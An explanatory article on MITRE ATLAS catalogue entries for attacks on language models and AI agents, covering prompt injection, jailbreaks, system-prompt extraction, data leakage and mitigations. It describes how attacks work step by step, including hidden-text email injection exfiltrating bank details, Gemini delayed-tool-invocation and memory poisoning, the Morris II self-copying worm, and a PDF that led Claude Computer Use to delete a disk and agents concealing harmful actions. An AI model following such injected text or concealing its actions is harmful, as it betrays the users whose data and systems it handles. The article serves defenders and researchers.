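# MITRE ATLAS entries for attacks on language models and AI agents, 2023 to 2025

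## What ATLAS records and how its language-model entries arrived

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a free public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. Its publisher, MITRE, is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Security people know MITRE better for ATT&CK, an older catalogue of how intruders behave inside ordinary computer networks. MITRE built ATLAS on the same plan, but for systems that contain a machine-learning model, where an attacker may not need to break any software in the usual sense.

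Microsoft and MITRE launched the first version of ATLAS in 2020, and a public website followed in June 2021 (MITRE, 2023). The catalogue then held 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Much of the early material concerned models that recognise or classify things. One case study describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, with losses of more than $77 million (MITRE, 2023). The first entries written for language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, came in October 2023. Entries for agents, which are language models that can act as well as answer, followed almost two years later.

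### Tactics, techniques and case studies

A tactic is what an attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the website, lists 16 tactics. Fourteen have a direct counterpart in ATT&CK, including Reconnaissance, Persistence and Exfiltration (moving stolen data out to the attacker). The other two exist only because the target is a model. AI Model Access covers gaining a way to query or inspect the model, and AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in copy of the target to practise on.

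A technique is a way of achieving a tactic, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique. Each has an identifier. For example, LLM (large language model) Prompt Injection is AML.T0051, and its sub-technique Indirect is AML.T0051.001. The website shows tactics as the columns of a matrix, with techniques underneath. A technique can serve more than one tactic. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Someone may do this to get past the model's guardrails (Defense Evasion) or to make it use functions they could not otherwise reach (Privilege Escalation).

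Identifiers are safer to cite than names because MITRE renames entries. AML.T0053, for example, began as LLM Plugin Compromise and is now AI Agent Tool Invocation, so a 2024 article and a 2026 article may use different names for the same entry.

ATLAS records its evidence in case studies, whose identifiers begin with AML.CS. Each case study breaks a single incident or demonstration into steps and attaches a technique to every step. Case studies include both crimes and experiments, so the number of them is not a count of crimes. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a real intrusion, ShadowRay, in which unknown attackers spent seven months exploiting a missing authorisation check in Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many machines. They stole sensitive data and mined cryptocurrency on other people's hardware. PoisonGPT was a demonstration.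 Its makers altered a language model so that it returned false information, then uploaded it to the largest public model library to show how easily others might adopt it.

The last component is the mitigation, a security concept or class of technology that can stop a technique from working. Colter and colleagues list five that MITRE added in autumn 2024, including guardrails, which limit what a model may output, and telemetry logging, which records who queried the model and how. None of the five descriptions includes a figure for how often the measure works.

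### What a language model reads

Understanding the language-model entries requires some knowledge of what goes into a language model. The model takes in text, called its context, and generates a continuation. In a commercial product, several parties have usually written parts of the context. The company that built the application writes a system prompt, which tells the model what its job is and what to avoid. The user types a message, and the software adds the earlier turns of the conversation. The context may also include documents the software has looked up and the output of other programs.

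This lookup is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An organisation indexes its documents, often in a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning instead of by exact words. When a user asks a question, the software searches the index and copies the best-matching passages into the context, and the model answers from them. The model doesn't change. This is cheap and works well, but anyone who can get a document into the index may get their own words into the model's context. MITRE's examples include ordinary routes such as email, shared drives and help-desk tickets.

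A tool is a function that the model can call, for example to send email, query a database or run code. The model generates a request with the tool's name and inputs. The surrounding software then runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. OpenAI called the early ChatGPT tools plugins. A language model connected to tools is an agent. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes about the user that the software adds to the context in later sessions.

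Text from the developer, the user, a stranger's email and a web page can all end up in one context, which the model receives as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Developers put markers between the parts, and AI companies train their models to give the system prompt more weight than a retrieved document. But the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and training gives the model a strong tendency to favor the system prompt without guaranteeing that it will.

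Programmers mostly solved a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the customer's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Nobody can do quite the same with a language model, because it receives both through one channel and because users often want it to treat text as instructions. If someone asks an assistant to deal with the requests in their inbox, the instructions in the emails are the task. The model has to infer from wording and position whether a sentence is an order to follow or material to summarise, and an attacker controls the wording.

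The ATLAS entry Special Character Sets (AML.T0069.000) covers attackers finding out which markers an application uses to separate the parts of a model's input. False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) covers a document containing a passage written to look like a separate document, which the model then treats as a genuine search result.

### One attack, step by step

Take an invented case. A building firm gives its staff an email assistant that can read incoming mail, search the firm's files and send messages. An attacker emails the firm an invoice. In the invoice, in white text on a white background, is a passage addressed to the assistant. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and it does three things that nobody at the firm asked for. In ATLAS terms:

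1. The assistant takes the hidden passage for an instruction and begins to follow it. This is LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001), and here it serves the tactic Initial Access.
2. It searches the firm's indexed files for bank details. This is Data from AI Services: RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000), under Collection.
3. It emails what it found to the attacker's address. This is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), under Exfiltration.

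The choice of tactic in step 1 follows *LLM Prompt Injection*, a page in MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, which describes prompt injection as a possible way to gain a foothold for later steps. A full case study would have more steps, because the white text has its own entry, LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068), and the attacker presumably researched the firm first.

Writing out an attack like this is useful because a defender can stop it at any step. If the firm can't reliably prevent the injection, it can still keep the bank details from being sent by requiring a person to approve each message to an outside address. The search and email tools both worked, so no software in this example has a bug in the ordinary sense.

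In the summer of 2023, ATLAS had no language-model entry for any of the three steps in this case. By the end of that year it had one for the injection, but an analyst would have had to file the other two steps under the broad headings LLM Data Leakage and LLM Plugin Compromise. In September 2025, it added specific entries for searching the files and for sending the data out by email.

### Feasible, demonstrated, realized

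In the September 2025 release MITRE also began to label each technique with the evidence behind it. It calls this label maturity, and there are three levels. The tests, from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), are:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** the technique has been effective in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack by friendly testers) or a demonstration, on a realistic AI-enabled system.
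- **Realized:** a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident against an AI-enabled system.

The 2026 data file lists Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) as feasible, AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) as demonstrated and LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) as realized. Of the 13 language-model entries that MITRE added in March 2025 and the 14 agent entries that it developed with the security company Zenity that September, 25 are demonstrated and two are realized. The two realized entries are LLM Prompt Crafting, which means writing a prompt that gets past a system's defences, and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. On this evidence, the newer part of the catalogue mostly records what researchers have shown to work on realistic systems, with much less about what criminals have done.

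The maturity labels need careful reading, though. Extract LLM System Prompt is labeled feasible, while a near-duplicate, the System Prompt sub-technique of Discover LLM System Information (AML.T0069.002), is labeled demonstrated. Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) is also labeled feasible, although MITRE's own description cites several real frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Perhaps the labels depend on which case studies MITRE has linked to an entry and not on everything in its description. A label is best read as a minimum, since criminals may already have used a technique labeled feasible. This matters more now that MITRE's website lets users filter the matrix by maturity. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents the filter as a way for defenders to set priorities.

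### The releases

ATLAS added its entries for language models and agents in six releases between October 2023 and November 2025. The table uses the entries' current names, except for LLM Plugin Compromise, and gives data versions and totals only for the last two releases.

| Release | Entries for language models and agents | Data version and totals |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | LLM Prompt Injection, with Direct and Indirect; LLM Jailbreak; LLM Plugin Compromise; Extract LLM System Prompt; LLM Data Leakage; Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM | — |
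| Autumn 2024 | Discover LLM Hallucinations; Publish Hallucinated Entities | — |
| March 2025 | LLM Prompt Self-Replication; Gather RAG-Indexed Targets; LLM Prompt Crafting; Retrieval Content Crafting; LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation, with Citations; LLM Prompt Obfuscation; Discover LLM System Information, with three sub-techniques; RAG Poisoning; False RAG Entry Injection | — |
| April 2025 | LLM Response Rendering; Drive-by Compromise, which includes web pages that carry a prompt injection | — |
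| September 2025 | AI Agent Context Poisoning, with Memory and Thread; Discover AI Agent Configuration, with three sub-techniques; Modify AI Agent Configuration; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; RAG Credential Harvesting; Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation; Data from AI Services, with two sub-techniques; LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | v5.0.0: 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations, 33 case studies |
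| November 2025 | Manipulate User LLM Chat History; Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application; Delay Execution of LLM Instructions; others | v5.1.0: 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations, 42 case studies |

MITRE announced the October 2023 entries on 6 November. Three case studies from that year supported them. One was PoisonGPT, and the other two were prompt injections, one against ChatGPT's plugins and one against MathGPT, a small application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer maths questions.

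MITRE then added few entries on language models. It published updates in January and March 2024, but none of the entries from AML.T0052 to AML.T0095 has a creation date in either month. The two additions that autumn both concern hallucination, in which a model generates false information. An attacker finds the name of a nonexistent software package that models often recommend, then publishes a malicious package under that name.

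MITRE added most of the material on retrieval in spring 2025 and the material on agents that autumn. The November release was much the larger of the last two, with 18 more techniques than in September, but much of the growth had little to do with language models specifically. It included deepfakes and some standard methods of network intrusion, such as OS Credential Dumping, which MITRE carried over from ATT&CK because a stolen login may also give access to an AI service.

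MITRE published the agent release in September 2025. Its updates page lists data v5.0.0 under September and a separate update under October, and the data file gives all 14 agent entries a creation date of 30 September. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, dates the release to October, possibly because it was announced then.

The November totals come from the same guide, which attributes them to MITRE's changelog. They are probably correct, since the guide's starting figures match MITRE's for September. But Vectra AI wrongly names Command and Control as the new sixteenth tactic, which has a creation date of April 2024 in the data file. The tactic that dates from late October 2025 is Lateral Movement, which covers how an intruder moves from one system to the next.

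Creation dates in the data file mostly agree with the releases, but they can be too late or too early, so a release page or announcement, where one exists, is a better guide to when the public could first read an entry. The two hallucination entries are dated 12 March 2025, but Colter and colleagues had announced them as part of the matrix on 30 September 2024. The sub-technique Triggered, which covers injections that wait for an event to set them off, is dated 4 November 2025, but a copy of MITRE's updates page from 22 October already lists it under v5.0.0. Zenity leaves Triggered out of its list of the entries it added with MITRE, which is why some accounts of the release count 14 new entries and others 15. The date for Reverse Shell is too early: it falls in April 2024, when MITRE published no update.

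MITRE has since moved to monthly releases and numbers its data by year and month. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) counts 101 techniques in version 2026.05. Version 2026.07 includes edits from as late as 31 July 2026.

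## Prompt injection: direct, indirect, triggered and self-copying

Many of the later language-model entries describe what an attacker does just before or after LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). MITRE defines this technique as a crafted input that causes a model to act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions and following the attacker's. Its three sub-techniques are Direct, Indirect and Triggered.

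Direct and Indirect prompt injection differ in which part of the context the attacker writes. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the context as C = (s, u, d), where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data that the software adds. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as information. In a direct injection the attacker's text is in u, and in an indirect injection it is in d. Prompt injection attacks the application's instructions, while a jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, though a single prompt can do both.

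### Direct injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and controls only the message they type, which the model receives along with the developer's system prompt. If the attack works, the model does the attacker's task instead of the developer's.

Direct injection often gains the attacker little. Someone who gets a translation app to write a poem could have used a free chatbot instead. The attack becomes serious when the application has something its users lack, such as a password, private data or the ability to run code. MathGPT, the small maths application in one of the first ATLAS case studies on language models, had a password and ran code.

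MathGPT used GPT-3 to turn each question into Python code because GPT-3 was bad at exact arithmetic but better at writing programs that did the arithmetic. The application then ran the code and showed the user both the code and the answer. MITRE dates the attack to 28 January 2023 and names the attacker as Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp, who was testing the application rather than trying to steal from it.

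Stumpp read about known injection prompts, tried the application, and began to suspect that it ran whatever code GPT-3 produced. Stumpp confirmed this by asking for a program that printed a greeting. Another prompt produced code that displayed the server's environment variables, which are settings that programs on the server can read. Among them was the API key the application used to pay for GPT-3, with which Stumpp could have used up the application's budget. A further prompt produced a program that never finished, and the application hung until its server restarted.

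Stumpp reported this to the MathGPT team and to Streamlit, the platform the application ran on. They replaced the key and began to filter certain prompts. The filter was probably the weaker fix, since an attacker can reword a prompt in many ways. It would have been safer to run the code in an isolated container with no key inside, which MITRE now recommends under Segmentation of AI Agent Components (AML.M0032). The same injection would then have done little more than change the application's answer.

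MITRE breaks the MathGPT case into nine steps, one of which has a label that fits poorly. It files the step that gained access under Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), which covers planting text for an AI system to read later, but Stumpp typed the prompts in and got the results immediately. MITRE created that entry in late October 2025 and revised the MathGPT record about a week later, so it may have added the label then.

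### Indirect injection

In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that another person's assistant will read, such as a web page, email or shared document, without interacting with the assistant directly. MITRE also includes images and screenshots if the software extracts text from them. The software adds this content to the model's context alongside the user's request. If the attack works, the model follows the attacker's instructions, using whatever access the user has given it.

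Indirect injection is harder for the attacker than typing into a chat box. The software has to fetch the planted text. The attacker usually can't see the conversation, has to guess which tools the assistant has, and may never learn why an attempt failed. The model may ignore an instruction that has nothing to do with the user's task, or mention it to the user. Even when the model follows the instruction, the attacker needs a way to send out any stolen data.

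Kai Greshake of Saarland University and colleagues showed in 2023 that the attack worked on a deployed product, Microsoft's Bing Chat. With the user's permission, Bing Chat could read the web pages open in the user's browser. The researchers put instructions for Bing Chat on a web page. If the user chatted while that page was open, the instructions made Bing Chat try to trick the user into revealing personal information and pass it to the attacker. The user didn't have to ask about the page. MITRE notes that an attacker could also plant the instructions on a social media site. The case is good evidence that the attack was possible, but its reliability is hard to judge because MITRE's summary gives no count of attempts.

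MITRE labels direct prompt injection as realized but indirect only as demonstrated. The second label seems out of date, because people outside the laboratory are clearly attempting indirect injection. One scan of 1.2 billion web addresses found more than 12,000 injections, about one in every 100,000, and Google measured a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026, as Damianakis and Psounis report. Some of the 12,000 may be jokes or researchers' tests, and a planted injection does not necessarily succeed in stealing anything.

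### Triggered injection and the Gemini demonstrations

MITRE's D3FEND page for AML.T0051.002, *Triggered*, defines the sub-technique as setting off an injection "via a user action or event that occurs within the victim's environment". The malicious text may be in that environment before the action or event occurs.

In a simple example of triggered injection, a support agent starts work whenever a customer files a ticket. An attacker files a ticket containing instructions, and the agent reads them without any employee having to act. The attacker controls both the text and the timing. MITRE probably had this kind of case in mind, because it applies Triggered only to agents, while Direct and Indirect also cover ordinary chatbots. The attack fails if the attacker has no way to start the agent or can't find out what starts it. ATLAS has a separate entry for finding this out, Activation Triggers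 (AML.T0084.002).

Delayed tool invocation is a harder case for the definition. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as Embrace the Red, developed it against Google's Gemini, then called Bard, in November 2023. Google had already blocked Gemini from calling the tool that opened the user's mail and documents when it read untrusted content such as an email. But Embrace the Red's *Google Gemini* reports that the block covered only the conversation turn in which the untrusted content arrived. Rehberger sent an email whose instructions were to take effect at the user's next request. Gemini summarised the email, the user asked something else, and Gemini then searched the user's files and copied a private document into the chat. The document did not leave the chat because Google had closed the known route for getting data out.

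A later demonstration did lasting damage. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how the same method wrote false facts into Gemini's long-term memory:

1. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary.
2. Hidden text in the document tells Gemini to add two things to the summary: an instruction to save certain facts if the user replies with one of a few common words, and a friendly question that invites such a reply.
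3. Gemini writes the summary, so the attacker's conditional instruction is now part of the conversation.
4. The user answers the question. This turn brings in no new untrusted document, so the block doesn't apply, and Gemini handles the saving as if the user had asked for it.

Rehberger's test gave Gemini a false nickname and a false age of 102, which it kept for later sessions. The attack works only if the user continues the same chat and replies with a suitable word. Anyone who reads the summary closely can see the conditional instruction, and Gemini shows a notice, with a link, whenever it saves a memory. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) calls the corruption permanent, but users can delete saved memories. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Rehberger replied that the harm to an individual could still be significant,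 and he had reported the underlying method more than a year before. According to the trade news site Techzine, Google restricted the links that Gemini could display but took no further steps against delayed invocation itself.

This is a triggered injection as the definition is worded, because the user's reply is a user action. But ATLAS has a closer match in Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094), which covers waiting for a keyword or the next interaction to get past a control like Google's. MITRE seems to classify the earlier Gemini demonstration this way in its own case study. PromptRiskDB's copy of the record, *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation*, labels the injection Indirect and lists the delay as a separate step under Defense Evasion.

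That is probably the better reading, because the injection took effect when Gemini summarised the email and only the tool call was delayed. On this view, Triggered covers events that cause a model to read the attacker's text, and AML.T0094 covers events that cause it to act on text it has already read. But MITRE doesn't draw this line in either definition. The sub-techniques also overlap, because Direct and Indirect describe where the injected text came from while Triggered describes what sets the injection off. The malicious support ticket, for example, is both indirect and triggered. Anyone who counts incidents by sub-technique should expect different analysts to have filed the same attack differently.

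### Writing, hiding and copying the prompt

LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) covers writing the injection and revising it until it works consistently. Attackers need to revise because the same prompt can work on one run and fail on the next. An attacker who can open their own account on the same product can practise there without alerting the victim.

LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) covers hiding the prompt from people or from automatic filters. White text, as in the building firm's invoice, works only against people. Encoding the prompt in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, may get it past a filter that looks for suspicious phrases, although a person may notice the gibberish. The model must still be able to read the disguised prompt, which limits how heavily an attacker can disguise it. When the entry was new, Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks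 Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* gave only visual tricks as examples, such as small text and hidden parts of a web page. MITRE's 2026 text adds encodings, image pixels, and the metadata of image and audio files.

LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061) covers prompt injections that make a model copy the injected prompt into its output. If another model reads that output, the process can repeat. The copying does no direct harm, so attackers usually combine it with other instructions, such as instructions to leak data.

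The case behind this entry is Morris II, a worm that Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi published in March 2024. A worm is an attack that spreads from one system to the next by itself. Morris II targeted an email assistant that stored every incoming message in a searchable index and wrote replies automatically, looking up related past messages for each one. The attacker sends one email containing a self-copying prompt, and the assistant indexes it. When the assistant later retrieves that email while answering someone else, the prompt makes it put private data and a copy of the prompt into the reply. The recipient's assistant then indexes the reply, without anyone having to click on anything.

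The researchers demonstrated both the spread and the leak. MITRE records this as an exercise on an email assistant, not an attack on the public. The demonstration can't establish whether such a worm would keep spreading outside a test. For that to happen, each infected mailbox would have to infect more than one other on average, as with a disease. Suppose an infected assistant retrieves the malicious email for ten replies, each to a different new person. If half of those people use a similar assistant and the model copies the prompt intact one time in ten, the average is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the worm dies out. If the model copies it intact half the time, the average is 2.5 and the worm spreads.

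### How often injection works

None of these entries includes a success rate, so an analyst who sees AML.T0051.001 in a report learns where the malicious text came from but not how often such text works.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful recent figures, from a three-week public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the contest, and some co-authors work for companies whose models were in it. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder for anyone to favour one.

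Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and gave the attacker one place to write, such as an email, a code comment or an advert on a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specific harmful action and then sent the user a reply that gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

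After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% for agents that called tools, 3.1% for agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% for coding agents. Damianakis and Psounis found that about 2% of the distinct entries in two earlier contests achieved their aim.

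These rates are per attempt, and attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need 8 tries for an even chance of beating Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 139 for Claude Opus 4.5. In practice, the chance varies by scenario. Attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but they beat Opus 4.5 in only 13. The average rate for Opus therefore includes 24 scenarios in which no attack succeeded.

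Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates understate how often agents took the harmful action, because the concealment rule usually excluded attempts in which the agent mentioned what it had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in only about half of those cases. An agent that emails a company's bank details to a stranger has still leaked them if it tells the user, although the user is better off knowing.

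The researchers also re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Of these, the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. These results suggest that the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions, and that an attacker who succeeds against the strongest model has a good chance against the rest.

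All 13 models date from 2025, and most ran with their extended reasoning switched off. Newer models may well do better. When the researchers tried the same attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, participants had no chance to adapt them to the newer model.

### Defences and their limits

Some of MITRE's mitigations depend on the model's behavior. Generative AI Guidelines (AML.M0021) are instructions to the model, for example to treat retrieved text as untrusted. They share a context with the attacker's text and can fail for the same reason a system prompt fails. Generative AI Model Alignment (AML.M0022) means training the model to behave as its developers intend. The competition suggests that training matters a great deal, since attack success rates varied widely between models of similar general ability, but no model's rate was zero.

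Other mitigations work outside the model. Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020) are filters that check prompts, retrieved documents, outputs and tool calls. Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components (AML.M0033) includes removing possible injections from data passed between tools. Both have to recognise an attack, and obfuscation is meant to prevent that. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past systems with a reported attack success rate of 0%. PromptRiskDB also lists AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024) as a mitigation for AML.T0051. Logs may help a company discover an attack, but they don't stop a model from following the attacker's text.

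Under Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data (AML.M0030), once untrusted text enters the context, the software stops calling tools automatically or asks the user to confirm each call. It doesn't have to recognise an injection to do this. Google did something similar with Gemini, but Rehberger got around it because the restriction lapsed after one turn. MITRE's wording has no such time limit. If the restriction lasts for as long as the untrusted text is in the context, waiting a turn doesn't help the attacker. PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS from May 2026 has no mitigation linked to the delayed-execution entry, although AML.M0030 seems to fit it well.

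An assistant that has read one outside email would need permission for every sensitive action in the rest of the conversation. This would be inconvenient, and people who see too many such requests may start to approve them without reading them. MITRE acknowledges the inconvenience in Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (AML.M0029), and advises matching the amount of oversight to the consequences of the action.

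In December 2025 both OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that developers can contain prompt injection but should not expect to eliminate it. Damianakis and Psounis describe this as broadly agreed in the field. Part of their argument is that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 different texts of 50 tokens, far too many to test. This matters because a language model has no separate channel for commands, so developers have to rely on training and testing, and neither can cover every case. The number of possible inputs would not be decisive on its own, since a database also accepts endless different inputs.

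For this reason, many practitioners assume that an agent is unsafe, however well the model behaves, if it can see private data, read untrusted content and send data out, as the building firm's email assistant could.

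## Jailbreaks, system-prompt extraction and data leakage

AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malware, no matter who makes them. LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) covers ways around that training. MITRE defines the technique as inducing a model to ignore or override its safety behaviour or guardrails, so that it produces output it should withhold.

This wording dates from spring 2026. The older text, preserved in insidejob's *LLM Jailbreak*, describes a jailbreak as bypassing "any controls, restrictions, or guardrails" on the model. Read literally, those restrictions would include a shoe shop's instruction to its chatbot to talk only about shoes. The new text puts more emphasis on safety training, though "guardrails" still covers filters that an application's developer has added.

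### Telling a jailbreak from an injection

An attack can be a jailbreak, an injection or both. It is a jailbreak if it gets the model to comply with a request that the model would have refused from someone using it directly, with no application involved. It is an injection if the attacker's text overrides an instruction from the application or its user.

Damianakis and Psounis give one example that is only a jailbreak and another that is only a prompt injection. In the first, the "grandma" exploit, the user asks the model to play their late grandmother, who supposedly used to recite forbidden information at bedtime. This is only a jailbreak if the model has no system prompt, because there is no instruction to override. In the second, the user gets a translation tool to write computer code. This is only an injection because a general chatbot would write the code if asked, and only the tool's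 developer had ruled it out.

One ATLAS case study involves both prompt injection and a jailbreak. In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer put instructions in a PDF file and tested them on Claude Computer Use, which lets Anthropic's model operate a computer. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jailbreak* records that when a user asked Claude to work with the file, it ran a command to delete everything on the user's disk. This was an injection because the user had asked for something else, and also a jailbreak because Claude should normally refuse such a destructive command. The text in the PDF avoided a refusal by claiming that the computer was a safe place to test dangerous commands and by encoding the command to disguise it.

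It is hard to tell from a prompt's wording whether it is a jailbreak or a prompt injection. The first jailbreak strategy MITRE lists is telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, which is also the standard form of prompt injection.

### Where a jailbreak fits in an attack

MITRE files LLM Jailbreak under Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation, but not under Initial Access or Impact. In ATLAS, a jailbreak is therefore an intermediate step in an attack. The attacker can already get text to the model, and the jailbreak removes an obstacle to what they want next, such as leaked information, phishing messages or the use of the model's tools. The 2026 data file lists prompt injection under Execution, although the technique's description also calls it a possible way to gain initial access.

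In May 2026, PromptRiskDB listed four case studies under LLM Jailbreak. All four were exercises by researchers and also involved prompt injection. In one, researchers found 20 flaws in 11 software frameworks for building language-model applications, and used prompt injection to run their own code on applications live on the internet.

None of the four is a pure jailbreak, in which someone talks a chatbot into giving dangerous information and then uses that information elsewhere. This is probably because ATLAS describes attacks on an organisation's systems, and a pure jailbreak may not harm the organisation that runs the chatbot. The omission is still strange, because people had been publishing working jailbreaks for years, including one social media user whose posts Colter and colleagues had already cited in 2024. The entry's maturity label was still "demonstrated" in PromptRiskDB's May copy,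 but MITRE had raised it to "realized" by July.

### Extracting the system prompt

The system prompt is in the context with everything else, so a model can repeat it if an attacker gets it to. MITRE covers this in Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056), first called LLM Meta Prompt Extraction. According to the entry, an attacker can use prompt injection or find the prompt in a configuration file. By the two questions above, the first method is normally an injection and not a jailbreak, since only the application's rules protect the prompt.

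MITRE lists system-prompt extraction under Exfiltration because it treats the prompt as intellectual property. When two companies build products on the same model, the wording of the system prompt may be much of what makes one product better than the other.

MITRE files the near-duplicate entry, System Prompt (AML.T0069.002), under Discovery. It covers attackers who read the prompt to learn what the application can do and how to get past its restrictions. The two entries differ only in the attacker's motive. A log of a chatbot disclosing its system prompt usually won't show why the user wanted it, so an analyst may have to guess or use both entries.

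An attacker can't be sure that the extracted text is real, because a model may invent a plausible system prompt. Asking again in several new conversations helps, since invented text is more likely to vary. A defender can use a filter to block answers that match the real prompt, but it may miss a translation or a paraphrase. It is safer for developers to assume that users will eventually read the system prompt, and to keep passwords and keys out of it.

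### Data leakage

LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) covers prompts that get a model to reveal sensitive information. According to MITRE, this information may come from the model's training data, data sources connected to the model, or other users.

These leaks need different fixes. If an assistant reveals records from a connected database, the company can limit the assistant's permissions to those of the user it is serving. If one user sees another's conversation, the fault is probably in how the software keeps sessions apart. But a model that has memorised part of its training data holds that information in its weights, the numbers set during training. The company can't block access to it by changing permissions, and has to filter the model's answers or retrain the model without the data.

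The main case of a training-data leak dates from 2023, when researchers recovered over 10,000 examples of training data from ChatGPT for about $200 in query costs. Some of the data identified real people. Because a model can also make up convincing personal details, the researchers used membership inference, a test of whether a given text was in the training set, to separate memorised text from invented text.

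Colter and colleagues use this case to illustrate a different ATLAS technique, Infer Training Data Membership, although it fits the definition of LLM Data Leakage at least as well. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT, so the $200 figure is not a reliable estimate of what the attack would cost today. The case still matters because it involved a commercial product rather than a laboratory model.

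### One entry for hundreds of methods

ATLAS divides prompt injection into three sub-techniques but covers jailbreaking in a single entry with none. That entry describes nine strategies, including role-play, fiction, encoding the request, and starting with harmless messages and gradually making them more dangerous. It also covers automated searches for prompts that work and changes to the model's weights.

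*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts published attacks on language models into 507 kinds, of which 316 are jailbreaks. The researchers, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, started with 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick out every attack the papers mentioned, merged the duplicates to get 2,521 distinct attacks, and used the model again to sort nearly all of them. People checked 200 of the model's classifications and judged 92% correct.

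The count of 507 kinds depends a lot on the researchers' choices. They added 106 that no paper in the collection mentioned, based on their own reasoning about possible threats. On the other hand, 60 kinds are catch-alls that each contain at least ten different techniques.

The 316 jailbreaks also don't match AML.T0054 exactly. Iyer and colleagues call an attack a jailbreak if the text comes from the user and an injection if it comes from an outside source. Their jailbreaks therefore include 27 kinds of instruction hijacking and 36 kinds of tool misuse and malicious code generation, many of which MITRE would file under other entries. Even without all 63, the one ATLAS entry corresponds to about 250 kinds of jailbreak.

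Iyer and colleagues drew a grid of four attacker aims and six types of defence that an attack might get around. They then checked which of the 24 cells were covered by three benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on models. HarmBench tests whether attacks can get a model to produce harmful content, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test indirect injection against agents. The study's main result is that these three together covered at most six cells, or 25%, and three more benchmarks added none. None of the six benchmarks tested attacks that make a model slow or expensive to run, although one published attack made models generate up to 46 times as many tokens.

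The 25% figure is a harsh measure, because about 80% of the 507 kinds of attack fall within those six cells. Surprisingly, the grid lists none under stealing data by indirect injection, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test this and it happened to the building firm. The researchers probably filed such attacks under hijacking the system's tools, so even a finer classification than MITRE's can fail to list an important attack separately.

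The grid is more useful for showing what a single jailbreak entry leaves out. The table covers attacks meant to get past safety training. The total is 377 rather than 316 because the grid sorts attacks by aim and includes methods for generating them.

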